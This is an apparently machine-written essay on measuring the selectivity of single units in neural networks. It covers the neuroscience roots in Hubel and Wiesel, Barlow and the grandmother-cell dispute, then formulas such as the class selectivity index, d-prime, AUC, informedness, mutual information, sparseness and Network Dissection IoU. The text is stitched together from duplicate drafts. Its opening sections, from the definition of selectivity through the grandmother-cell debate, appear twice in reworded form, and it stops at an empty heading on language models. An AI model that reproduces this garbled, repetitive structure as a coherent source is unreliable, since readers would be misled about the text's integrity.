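# Selectivity of single neurons as a measure of interpretability: what it captures and where it misleads

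## What it means for a neuron to be selective, and why this is read as meaning

An artificial neural network is made of many simple computing elements, called neurons or units, that together turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "dog". Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, but nobody assigns any unit a job, so interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what the units do. One of their older tools is selectivity, which measures how unevenly a unit responds to different kinds of input. A unit that responds strongly to dogs and hardly at all to anything else is selective for dogs, and is easily read as a dog detector. That reading assumes that the unit stands for something a person can name and that the network uses it to detect dogs. Neuroscientists interpreted brain cells the same way decades earlier, and debated the practice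 at length.

### A small image classifier

An image network might sort photographs into four classes, or labels: bus, boat, dog and flower. Each photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The early layers are convolutional, which means that they slide a small filter, a set of learned weights, across the grid. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting grid of totals is a feature map, or channel. Its entries are large where the photograph contains the pattern that fits the filter, such as an edge or a patch of yellow. Later layers process the feature maps of earlier layers in the same way. The last layer computes a score for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest score.

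From here on, a unit means either a single neuron or a whole feature map. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given photograph. A feature map outputs many numbers, so its activation can be taken as their average over all positions. To measure a unit's selectivity, we run a few hundred labelled photographs through the network and record the unit's activation for each. The selectivity score is calculated from this list of labels and activations alone.

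Ablation, by contrast, is an intervention. The experimenter fixes the unit's activation at zero, or at its average over many photographs, and runs the same photographs through the network again. If accuracy falls, the network was using the unit for at least some of them. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the network wasn't using the unit or other units compensated for its loss.

### From tuned cells to word-like cells

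The habit of describing a neuron by what excites it comes from recordings in animals. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining shapes of light into their eyes. One of the forty-five cells they studied thoroughly responded weakly to a small round spot and not at all to a large spot that covered its whole receptive field, the patch of retina from which light could influence it. It fired strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light but did not respond to a horizontal one. As the experimenters turned the slit from horizontal towards vertical, the response appeared and rose quickly to its maximum.

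They could also explain why the cell responded more to a vertical slit than to a horizontal one. Light excited the cell in a central vertical strip and inhibited it on either side. The vertical slit filled the strip and missed the flanks, whereas a horizontal one covered a little of the strip and much more of the flanks. The finding depended heavily on the choice of shapes, since someone who had tried only large spots would have concluded that the cell was unresponsive.

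The standard summary of such a cell is its tuning curve, which *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines as a plot of the neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus, here the angle of the slit. People usually label the cell by the curve's peak, so this one is "tuned to vertical". Class selectivity in an image classifier is the same idea with classes in place of angles, so the smooth curve becomes a row of bars in no particular order.

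In 1972, the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a general theory to connect neurons that respond to simple stimuli, such as a slit of light, with the perception of objects, such as a dog. He presented it in *Single Units and Sensation* as five "dogmas" and admitted it was speculative. In one, he proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolises. In another, he proposed that fast firing in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its trigger feature, the pattern it is matched to, is present. Together, these two dogmas let us read a neuron as a word and its activation as a degree of confidence. People read selective units in classifiers in much the same way today.

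The best-known evidence for word-like neurons comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), a study of eight people with epilepsy. Their doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to find where the seizures began. In a first session, each patient saw about ninety pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers later showed three to eight different views of whatever had caused a neuron to respond.

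The electrodes picked up 343 single cells and 650 clusters of cells too close to separate. Of these 993, only 132 responded to any picture, and those responded on average to 2.8 per cent of the pictures shown. One cell responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but barely or not at all to the other eighty pictures, even those of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A single threshold on its firing separated the seven from the rest without error. Another cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, which have no visual pattern in common. Perhaps the most telling recording came from a cluster that responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, so the activity seems to have followed what the patient took the picture to show.

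Of the 132 cells, 51, or about one in twenty of all those recorded, responded to different views of the same thing. The researchers did not conclude that each of these cells stands for one person or object. Eight of the 51 responded to two different things, and a session lasted about half an hour, enough to show only a tiny part of what a person might see. If researchers can find a picture that drives a cell in so short a time, the cell probably also responds to things they did not show.

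### The grandmother-cell dispute

A "grandmother cell" is a nickname for the idea that the brain has a neuron, or a set of identical neurons, for each thing it knows. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski made a serious proposal of this kind in 1967. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the nickname to a fictional story that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, however she is displayed, and destroys them all in one patient. The patient still knows what a mother is and remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but he cannot say who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Later discussions often left out that the surgeon finds the cells by recording from them, but shows that they carried the idea of the mother by removing them.

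The rival view is that representations are distributed, meaning that a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing and each unit helps represent many things. Most psychologists who built network models took this for granted when Bowers (2009), in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, argued that the recordings fitted the opposite, "localist" view at least as well. His hypothesis is milder than the nickname "grandmother cell" suggests. As he later restated it in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, a neuron stands for one familiar category, such as a known person, an object or a word. It responds most to that category but may respond somewhat to similar ones, so a weak response to a second face doesn't count against the hypothesis. The brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold.

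Plaut and McClelland (2010) began their reply, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, with that distinction. Bowers had written that what matters is whether a neuron "codes for" more than one thing, not whether it responds to more than one, but he had not defined "codes for". They suggested that he must mean where the system keeps its knowledge, which in a network is in the connections. Their example was a well-known model of reading with one unit for each word. The input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", so an observer cannot tell from activity alone which word a unit is for. But if the unit for "time" is removed, the model no longer treats "time" as a word. On this reading, Bowers's claim is about the effect of removing a neuron, which none of the recordings he relied on tests.

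Their second objection was about sampling. In one study of monkeys, a single cell out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. The cell might have been responding to some part of that face that untested faces share. Showing that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. The best available substitute is to estimate how sparse the responses are, meaning how small a share of neurons any one thing activates. Plaut and McClelland cited an estimate that a familiar picture activates about two in a thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, or about two million cells, and that each cell may respond to between 50 and 150 different objects.

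They also pulled apart two properties that a phrase like "highly selective" runs together. A neuron can respond to very few things, and the things it responds to can be related or unrelated. A cell in a rat's hippocampus may fire in one place in one enclosure and in a quite different place in another, very similar enclosure. Its activity is sparse, but it has no single meaning. (Machine-learning researchers call a unit with several unrelated meanings polysemantic.)

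The hardest objection to localist coding, in which each unit stands for one thing, concerned what counts as one thing. Someone eating a piece of toast has never seen that piece before, so they must recognise it from experience with other toast. A localist could assign a unit to toast in general, but toast varies in its bread, its browning, and whether it has butter or Marmite on it. However many units the localist adds for such differences, some distinction that matters in some context will be missing. If every piece ever eaten instead gets its own unit, recognising the next one draws on all of those units at once, which is a distributed representation.

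Bowers replied in 2010 that his theory requires a unit only for what a person can identify. If McClelland cannot tell one of his tulips from the others, a general tulip unit is enough, and a tulip is present when that unit passes its threshold. What makes each flower look different may come from other neurons active at the same time, throughout the visual system. This addresses the worry that the brain would run out of neurons. I think it answers the toast example less well, because it puts the differences between slices back in a pattern over many cells, where Plaut and McClelland had put them.

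## What it means for a neuron to be selective, and why this is read as meaning

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing elements, called neurons or units, which together turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "dog". Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, but nobody assigns each unit a role. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what the network is doing. One of their older tools is selectivity, which measures how unevenly a unit responds to different kinds of input. A unit that responds strongly to dogs and hardly at all to anything else is selective for dogs, and is easy to see as a dog detector. This interpretation assumes that the unit stands for something a person can name and that the network relies on it to detect dogs. Neuroscientists interpreted brain cells in the same way decades earlier,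 and argued about it at length.

### A small image classifier

An image network might sort photographs into four classes, or labels: bus, boat, dog and flower. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The early layers are convolutional: a small set of learned weights, called a filter, slides across the grid. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. These totals form a new grid, called a feature map or channel. Its entries are large wherever the photograph contains the pattern that fits the filter, such as an edge or a patch of yellow. Later layers process the feature maps of earlier layers in the same way. The last layer computes a score for each of the four classes, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

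From here on, a unit means either a single neuron or a whole feature map. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given photograph. A feature map outputs many numbers, so one can use their average over all positions. A selectivity score is a formula that uses only the labels of a set of photographs, perhaps a few hundred, and one unit's activation for each.

In ablation, by contrast, the experimenter intervenes by fixing the unit's activation at zero, or at its average over many photographs, and then runs the same photographs through the network again. If accuracy falls, the network was relying on the unit for at least some of them. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the network didn't use the unit or other units compensated for its loss.

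### From tuned cells to word-like cells

The habit of describing a neuron by what excites it comes from recordings in animals. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining shapes of light into the animals' eyes. They studied forty-five cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. One cell responded weakly to a small round spot and not at all to a large spot that covered its whole receptive field, the patch of retina from which light could influence it. It fired strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light. It did not respond to a horizontal slit, but as the experimenters turned the slit towards the vertical, the response appeared and rose quickly to its maximum.

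They could also explain why the cell responded better to a vertical slit than to a horizontal one. Light excited the cell in a central vertical strip and inhibited it in the flanks on either side. The vertical slit filled the strip and missed the flanks, whereas a horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and much more of the flanks. The result depended on the choice of shapes, because someone who had tried only large spots would have concluded that the cell was unresponsive.

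The standard summary of such a cell is its tuning curve. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines this as a plot of the neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus, here the angle of the slit. People usually label the cell by the curve's peak, so this one is "tuned to vertical". Class selectivity in an image classifier applies the same idea to classes instead of angles, and the smooth curve becomes a row of bars in no particular order.

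In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a general theory linking neurons that respond to simple stimuli, such as a slit of light, to the perception of complex things, such as a dog. He stated it as five "dogmas" and admitted that it was speculative. One dogma was that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolises. Another was that fast firing in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its trigger feature, the pattern that sets it off, is present. Together, these two dogmas let one read a neuron as a word and its activation as a degree of confidence, which is roughly how people read a selective unit in a classifier today.

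The best-known evidence for word-like neurons came from epilepsy patients. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to find where their seizures began. In a first session, each patient saw around ninety pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Later, the researchers showed three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response.

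The electrodes picked up 343 single cells and 650 clusters of cells whose signals the researchers could not separate. Of these 993, only 132 responded to any picture, and those responded on average to 2.8 per cent of the pictures shown. One cell responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and barely or not at all to the other eighty pictures, even those of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A single threshold on its firing separated the seven from the rest without error. Another cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name, which have no visual pattern in common. One of the clusters responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, so its activity seems to have followed what the patient thought the picture showed.

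Fifty-one of the 132 cells (about one in twenty of all those recorded) responded to different views of the same thing. The researchers did not conclude that each of these 51 stands for one person or object. Eight of them responded to two, and a session of about half an hour could cover only a tiny part of what a person might see. If a cell responds to a picture found in so short a search, it probably also responds to other things that were not shown.

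### The grandmother-cell dispute

The idea that the brain has a neuron, or a set of identical neurons, for each thing it knows is nicknamed the "grandmother cell". Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name to a tall tale that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the tale, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, in whatever form she appears, and destroys all of them in one patient. The patient still knows what a mother is and remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but he cannot say who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed a similar idea in 1967. Lettvin's surgeon finds the cells by recording, but removing them is what shows that they carried the idea of the mother. Later discussions often had only recordings as evidence.

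The rival view is that representations are distributed, meaning that a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing and each unit helps represent many things. This was the common view in psychological modelling when *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (Bowers, 2009) defended the opposite, "localist" view. In Bowers's later restatement, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, a neuron stands for one familiar category, such as a known person, an object or a word. The neuron responds most to that category and may respond somewhat to similar ones, and the brain identifies the category when the firing passes a threshold. A weak response to a second face therefore doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

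Bowers had written that what matters is whether a neuron "codes for" more than one thing, not whether it merely responds to more than one, but he did not say what coding for something consists in. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, suggested that he must mean where the system stores its knowledge, which in a network is in the connections. Their example was a well-known model of reading with one unit for each word. The input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", so an observer cannot tell from activity alone which word a unit is for. But if the unit for "time" is removed, the model no longer recognizes "time" as a word. On this reading, Bowers's claim is about the effect of removing a neuron, which recordings of selective cells do not test.

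They also objected that the samples were far too small. In one study of monkeys, one cell out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. It might have been responding to some part of that face that other, untested faces share. Showing that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. The best available substitute is an estimate of how sparse the responses are. Plaut and McClelland cited an estimate for the medial temporal lobe that a familiar picture activates about two neurons in a thousand, or some two million cells, and that each cell may respond to between 50 and 150 different objects.

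A phrase like "highly selective" also runs together two properties that they pulled apart. A neuron can respond to very few things, and the things it responds to can be related or unrelated. A cell in a rodent's hippocampus may fire in one place in one enclosure and in a quite different place in another, very similar enclosure. Its activity is sparse, but it has no single meaning. (Machine-learning researchers call a unit with several unrelated meanings polysemantic.)

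The hardest objection to localist coding concerned what counts as one thing. Bowers presumably ate a particular piece of toast one morning in February 2009. He had never encountered that piece before, so he must have recognised it from experience with other toast. A localist could assign one unit to toast in general, but toast varies in the kind of bread, how brown it is, and whether it has butter or Marmite on it. Wherever the localist stops adding units, they will miss some distinction that matters in some context. If every piece ever eaten gets its own unit instead, recognising the next one draws on all of those units at once, which makes the representation distributed.

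Bowers answered in 2010 that his theory needs a unit only for what a person can identify. If McClelland cannot tell one of his tulips from the others, a general tulip unit is enough, and he identifies a tulip when that unit passes its threshold. Other neurons active at the same time, at every level of the visual system, may make each flower look different. This answers the worry that the brain would run out of neurons. It is a weaker answer to the toast example, because a pattern over many cells again represents the differences between slices, as Plaut and McClelland had proposed.

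Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argued that it is hard to say from real data whether a code is distributed, localist or made of grandmother cells, since all of these lie on one continuum. They proposed measuring sparseness instead. They also doubted that the whole brain uses one scheme, since early sensory areas may use distributed codes and higher areas sparser ones. Replacing the categories with a number is sensible, and a selectivity score does much the same for a unit in a network. But such a number describes activity, so it doesn't answer Plaut and McClelland's earlier question about the connections.

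Researchers still disagree about whether the brain has cells for individual faces. In 2017, Chang and Tsao reported that cells in monkey cortex respond to single dimensions of a "face space", with some 200 cells jointly coding a face. They took this to rule out such cells. Bowers objected that the monkeys had seen unfamiliar human faces, for which no theory predicts a dedicated cell.

### Three questions about one unit

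In an artificial network an experimenter can read every connection and remove any unit, so much of what the neuroscientists had to argue about is open to a direct test. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accordingly treat what a unit responds to and how much it matters as separate analyses, the first descending from Hubel and Wiesel and the second relying on ablation. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) add a further division. An encoding model predicts a neuron's response from features of the input, while a decoding model runs the other way and predicts the features from the response. Neither establishes that the system needs the information, which takes an intervention. That leaves three questions, and people often expect one selectivity score to answer all of them:

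- What drives the unit?
- What can an observer read from it?
- What does the rest of the network do with it?

Even in a neuron with a simple tuning curve, the stimulus that drives it hardest is not always the one an observer can best recover from its firing. Butts and Goldman calculated which stimuli a neuron with a bell-shaped curve encodes best. When its firing was only slightly noisy, these stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, near the steepest part of the curve, where a small change in the stimulus makes a large change in the firing. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus moved to the peak.

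The third question is easiest to see with an invented unit from the bus, boat, dog and flower classifier. The unit is a feature map whose activation grows with the amount of yellow in the picture. The test set has a hundred photographs of each class. Eighty of the buses are yellow and give an activation of 10, twenty of the flowers are yellow and give 5, and everything else gives 0. The average is 8 for buses, 1 for flowers and 0 for boats and dogs, so the unit counts as a bus unit under any reasonable score. An observer who sees only its activation can also identify most of the buses, because in these photographs 10 always means a bus.

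Suppose the yellow unit has only one connection to the last layer, with a weight of −0.5 to the score for boat. In a photograph of a yellow bus beside a lake, the other units give 12 points to bus and 14 to boat. The yellow unit subtracts 5 points from boat, leaving 9, so the network correctly classifies the photograph as a bus. With the unit fixed at zero, boat wins with 14. With it fixed at 2.25, its average over the four hundred photographs, boat still wins with about 12.9. The unit detects yellow and an observer can use it to find buses, but its only direct effect on the output is to lower the score for boat.

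Each answer can also change without the others changing. If we repainted all the buses red, only the yellow flowers would activate the unit, and we would classify it as a flower unit by the same score, even though its filter and its connection to boat hadn't changed. If we instead kept the buses yellow and set the connection to zero, the unit's activations, and therefore its selectivity score, wouldn't change, but ablating it would no longer change any of the network's answers.

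## Computing a selectivity score

There are many ways to calculate a selectivity score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 formulas, most of them already in use. They can give very different verdicts on the same unit. (Scores built from a unit's effect on the output are a separate family.)

Suppose the image classifier now has ten classes, and the test set has a thousand photographs of each. Four invented units show how the formulas differ:

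- The noisy bus unit outputs 10 for half of the buses and for 5 per cent of the photographs in every other class, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 5 for buses and 0.5 for each other class.
- The five-class unit outputs 2 for every photograph of a bus or of four other classes, and 0 for the remaining five classes.
- The bus detector outputs 10 for every bus and 0 for everything else.
- The one-image unit outputs 10 for a single photograph of a bus and 0 for the other 9,999 photographs.

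### Comparing class averages

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from similar indices in neuroscience. It needs only the unit's mean activation for each class:

index = (highest class mean − mean over the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean over the other classes)

Some papers call it CCMAS, for class-conditional mean activation selectivity. As long as no activation is negative, it runs from 0, when all classes have the same mean, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. The noisy bus unit has an index of (5 − 0.5) / (5 + 0.5), or 0.82. A dead unit, which never activates, would give zero divided by zero, so *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) adds a tiny constant to the denominator to make the score 0.

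The index uses only averages, so it doesn't measure how much activations vary within a class. A unit with an activation of exactly 5 for every bus and exactly 0.5 for everything else would also score 0.82, and a single threshold would separate the buses perfectly, whereas the noisy bus unit misses half of them.

The one-image unit is a more serious problem. Its mean is 0.01 for buses and 0 for every other class, so its index is 1, the same as the bus detector's. Any unit that activates for only one photograph has an index of 1, and would still have it if all the labels were shuffled. This was a practical concern for Leavitt and Morcos because they were training networks to have a higher index, which a network could achieve by making its units activate for very few images. They checked for this by counting how many images activated each unit.

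The index can also be low for a unit that carries a lot of information about the class. The five-class unit has a highest class mean of 2 and a mean of 0.89 over the other nine classes, which gives an index of 0.38. When Morcos and colleagues introduced the index, they acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class will score low.

Finally, the index depends on where zero lies. If we add 5 to every activation of the noisy bus unit, its means become 10 and 5.5, and its index falls from 0.82 to 0.29. Yet the next layer could cancel the added 5 by adjusting its own constants, so that the network's answers stay the same. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, constructed an extreme case in which a unit responds strongly to everything but slightly more to one class. Its index is only 0.06, although the images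 that activate it most all belong to that class.

Signal detection theory offers a measure without this problem, called d-prime. It divides the difference between the class and the rest by their typical spread:

d-prime = (class mean − mean of the rest) / √(average of the two variances)

For the noisy bus unit, the standard deviation is 5 among buses and about 2.2 among the other photographs, so d-prime is about 1.17. Adding 5 to every activation doesn't change d-prime, because the difference of means and the spread stay the same. Multiplying every activation by ten changes neither d-prime nor the index, but it increases the difference of means, which some studies use on its own, tenfold.

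Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, used a variant of d-prime that divides by the sum of the two standard deviations. He wanted to test whether a network trained only on broad labels, such as "flowers", also learns to tell orchids from other flowers. For each neuron, he compared one kind of flower with the remaining flowers, not with all other images. The choice of comparison group matters as much as the formula here, because a neuron that separates flowers from trucks perfectly may not separate orchids from roses at all.

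Both versions describe each group by its mean and spread, which works best when activations form a bell-shaped curve. But many units output exactly zero for most images and have a long tail of larger values. For the bus detector, both spreads are zero, so d-prime is infinite.

### Ranking the images

Another approach is to look at the photographs that activate a unit most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, took the top 60 images for each unit, cut out the regions responsible for the activation, and showed them to paid workers online. The workers named a theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit it. A unit's precision was the share of images that fit. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent.

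Later studies mostly replaced the workers with class labels. They take the N images that activate a unit most and report the share that belong to the most common class. This is cheaper, but it measures something different. A worker could label a unit "wheels" or "blue" and give it a high precision. With class labels, a wheel unit's top images would be divided among buses, cars and bicycles, so its precision would be low.

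The choice of N matters too. Zhou and colleagues used 60, and Leavitt and Morcos used the number of test images per class, which was 1,000 in one dataset and 50 in another. If there are a thousand buses, a top-60 precision of 1 doesn't measure how the unit responds to the other 940. The score can't exceed 50/60, or 0.83, if there are only fifty. The one-image unit scores low, as it should, because 59 of its top 60 images are photographs tied at zero, so only about 11 per cent of the 60 are buses.

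Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, also worked from the top images, but they weighted each one by its activation. Their aim was a kind of catalogue, in which one could look up neurons by the properties they are selective for. They took up to a hundred image crops per neuron and added up the activation that each class contributed. They then counted the smallest number of classes, M, that together accounted for a fixed share of the total. With N crops, the class index is

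(N − M) / (N − 1)

The score is 1 if one class is enough and 0 if every crop comes from a different class. It was designed for a network with a thousand classes and would work poorly for our ten. With a hundred crops, M, the number of classes needed, could be at most 10, so no neuron could score below about 0.91.

Their colour index starts from an average of the same crops, again weighted by activation. The average keeps a colour that the crops share and turns greyish if they don't share one. The index is the angle between the main direction in which the average's colours vary and the axis from black to white, divided by 90 degrees. It needs no class labels. Rafegas and colleagues used it to find, for example, a neuron for red mushrooms in the fourth convolutional layer.

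One neuron in the catalogue, from the second convolutional layer, was highly selective for digital clocks. But a neuron in that layer receives input from a patch of only 27 by 27 pixels, which would rarely contain a whole clock. Its high selectivity index presumably comes from responding to some small pattern, such as a glowing bar, that is common in photographs of digital clocks and rare elsewhere.

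The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses the entire ranking, not just the top. The ROC curve plots the share of bus photographs with activations above a threshold against the share of other photographs above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bus photograph gives a higher activation than a randomly chosen photograph of something else, with ties counting as half. A unit whose activation is unrelated to whether the photograph shows a bus has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every bus first has an AUC of 1. The noisy bus unit's AUC is 0.73 and the one-image unit's is 0.5005. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so any transformation that preserves that order, such as adding 5 or taking logarithms, leaves it unchanged.

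An AUC below 0.5 means that the unit responds less to the class than to the rest, so *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) measures a cell's selectivity as the distance from 0.5 in either direction. To see which cells differed from chance, the researchers shuffled the labels many times and checked whether the real AUC fell outside the middle 95 per cent of the shuffled values. In their simulated networks, between 14 and 82 per cent of cells passed, though nobody had designed the connections to make cells selective. Most were only weakly selective. A significant AUC is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be close to 0.5.

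### Setting a threshold

To use a unit as a detector, one has to pick a threshold and call everything above it a bus. Recall is then the share of buses above the threshold, specificity is the share of other photographs below it, and

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

A unit that activates for everything has a recall of 1 but a specificity of 0, so its informedness is 0. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, recommends informedness because recall and precision are biased when used alone, and a system can score higher on either of them while having lower informedness. Gale and colleagues calculated informedness for every class and threshold and kept the highest value. For the noisy bus unit, that value is 0.5 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.45.

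Informedness doesn't depend on how common the class is, which helps when comparing datasets but can hide many false alarms. The noisy bus unit activates for 500 buses and 450 other photographs, so its precision at this threshold is 53 per cent. Suppose we added classes until there were a thousand, and the unit activated for 5 per cent of the photographs in each new one. Its informedness would still be 0.45, but it would activate for almost 50,000 photographs of other things, and its precision would be 1 per cent.

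Rare classes cause a related problem. Suppose ten of our 10,000 photographs show minibuses, another ten show trolleybuses, and a unit activates for exactly these twenty. If we test it as a minibus unit, its recall is 1 and its specificity is 0.999, so its informedness is 0.999. Its AUC is 0.9995. Both scores are nearly perfect, but the precision of 0.5 shows that only half of the photographs that activate the unit are of minibuses.

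Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a test. They took the correct labels for a neuron, deleted half of them at random, and checked whether the score fell, as it should. The version of AUC used here fell for only 53 per cent of neurons and the difference of means for 60 per cent, whereas the plain correlation between activation and label fell for 99 per cent. The scores that failed mostly did so on rare concepts. (Anyone reading that paper should know that its "precision" and "recall" are swapped relative to Gale and colleagues', because it treats the label as a prediction of the activation and not the other way round.)

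Recall at perfect precision is much stricter than informedness. Gale and colleagues found the image that activated a unit most, noted its class, and counted how many images of that class activated the unit more than every image of any other class. The score is that count divided by the size of the class. A score of 1 means that every image of the class activates the unit more than any other image does, which makes the unit localist in the sense that Bowers, a co-author, had defended for the brain. The noisy bus unit scores 0, because some photographs of other things activate it as strongly as any bus. A single mislabelled photograph at the top could have the same effect on an otherwise perfect unit, so Gale and colleagues also reported recall at 95 per cent precision.

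### Counting bits

Each of the scores so far singles out one class. Mutual information asks instead how much a unit's activation tells us about the label, whichever class it is. Before seeing the activation, an observer who knows only that ten classes are equally common faces an uncertainty of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty once they see the activation:

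I = Σ p(a, c) log₂ [ p(a, c) / ( p(a) p(c) ) ]

Here p(a, c) is the share of photographs with activation a and class c, p(a) is the share with activation a, p(c) is the share with class c, and the sum runs over all combinations of a and c.

The five-class unit always narrows the ten possible classes to five, so it carries exactly 1 bit. The bus detector carries only 0.47 bits. It tells the observer the class when the photograph shows a bus, but nine times out of ten it only rules out one class. The noisy bus unit carries 0.095 bits, about a fifth as much as the detector, and the one-image unit carries about 0.0003 bits. The five-class unit therefore carries the most information about the class, even though it has the lowest class selectivity index of the four.

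Morcos and colleagues therefore used mutual information alongside their selectivity index. They found that batch normalisation, a common training technique, lowered the index of feature maps but raised their mutual information.

The result depends on which labels we use. If the labels record only whether a photograph shows a bus, the five-class unit carries 0.11 bits instead of 1. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses a yes-or-no label for each concept and compares a neuron's information about one concept with its information about the others. This selectivity score tends to be higher with fewer concepts, so scores from concept sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

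Mutual information is also harder to estimate than the other scores. Real activations take many values, so one usually groups them into bins, and with limited data some bins will contain more buses than others by chance. For a unit unrelated to the classes, the expected estimate is roughly (bins − 1)(classes − 1) / (2 × images × ln 2) bits. With ten bins, ten classes and a thousand images, that is 0.06 bits, more than half of the noisy bus unit's true mutual information. One should therefore compare the estimate with the value expected by chance, obtained either by shuffling the labels or from a formula, which *In Search of Grandmother Cells* provides.

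### Measuring sparseness

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman's proposal to measure sparseness needs a formula too. A standard one in neuroscience bears the names of Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls:

sparseness = (mean activation)² / mean of the squared activations

For a unit that is either off or on at a fixed level, this equals the share of photographs that turn it on. It is 0.5 for the five-class unit, 0.1 for the bus detector and 0.0001 for the one-image unit. A lower number means a sparser response, but some papers subtract the number from 1 and rescale the result so that higher means more selective.

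The formula doesn't use labels, so it is easy to apply, but it cannot distinguish a unit that activates for all the buses from one that activates for a thousand unrelated photographs. The noisy bus unit scores 0.095, almost the same as the detector, though it misses half of the buses. Another score that needs no labels is kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses it to compare neurons in language and image models.

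If we apply the same formula to one photograph and all the units in a layer, it instead measures how few units respond to that photograph. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli* (2016) calls the spread of one neuron's responses over images "single-neuron selectivity" and the spread over neurons for one image "population sparseness". Its data were the responses of 674 neurons to 806 images, which gave 674 selectivity values and 806 sparseness values.

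### Comparing a feature map with labelled pixels

All of these scores treat a photograph as a single item. For a feature map, we can also ask whether it is active in the right place. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a set of images in which people or programs had labelled the pixels with objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Their method has four steps:

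1. Run all the images through the network and find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, filling in values between the original positions.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches that level.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are either marked or labelled, adding up over all the images.

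The result is the intersection over union, or IoU. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its IoU for some concept exceeded 0.04, and named it after the concept with the highest score.

The low cut-off of 0.04 is partly justified because the marked area is tiny by design. If a concept covers 5 per cent of all pixels and the unit marks 0.5 per cent of all pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel is correct. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a unit that locates aeroplanes with an IoU of only 0.09.

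But the cut-off also admits much weaker units. IoU combines precision P and recall R, now counted in pixels:

IoU = PR / (P + R − PR)

A unit passes with a precision of 1 and a recall just above 0.04. It also passes with both at 0.08, when more than nine out of ten marked pixels lie outside the concept, so it helps to report precision and recall separately. As Bau and colleagues pointed out, the method is also limited to the concepts in the dataset, so a unit that responds to something nobody labelled will get a low score.

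### Activation rates in language models

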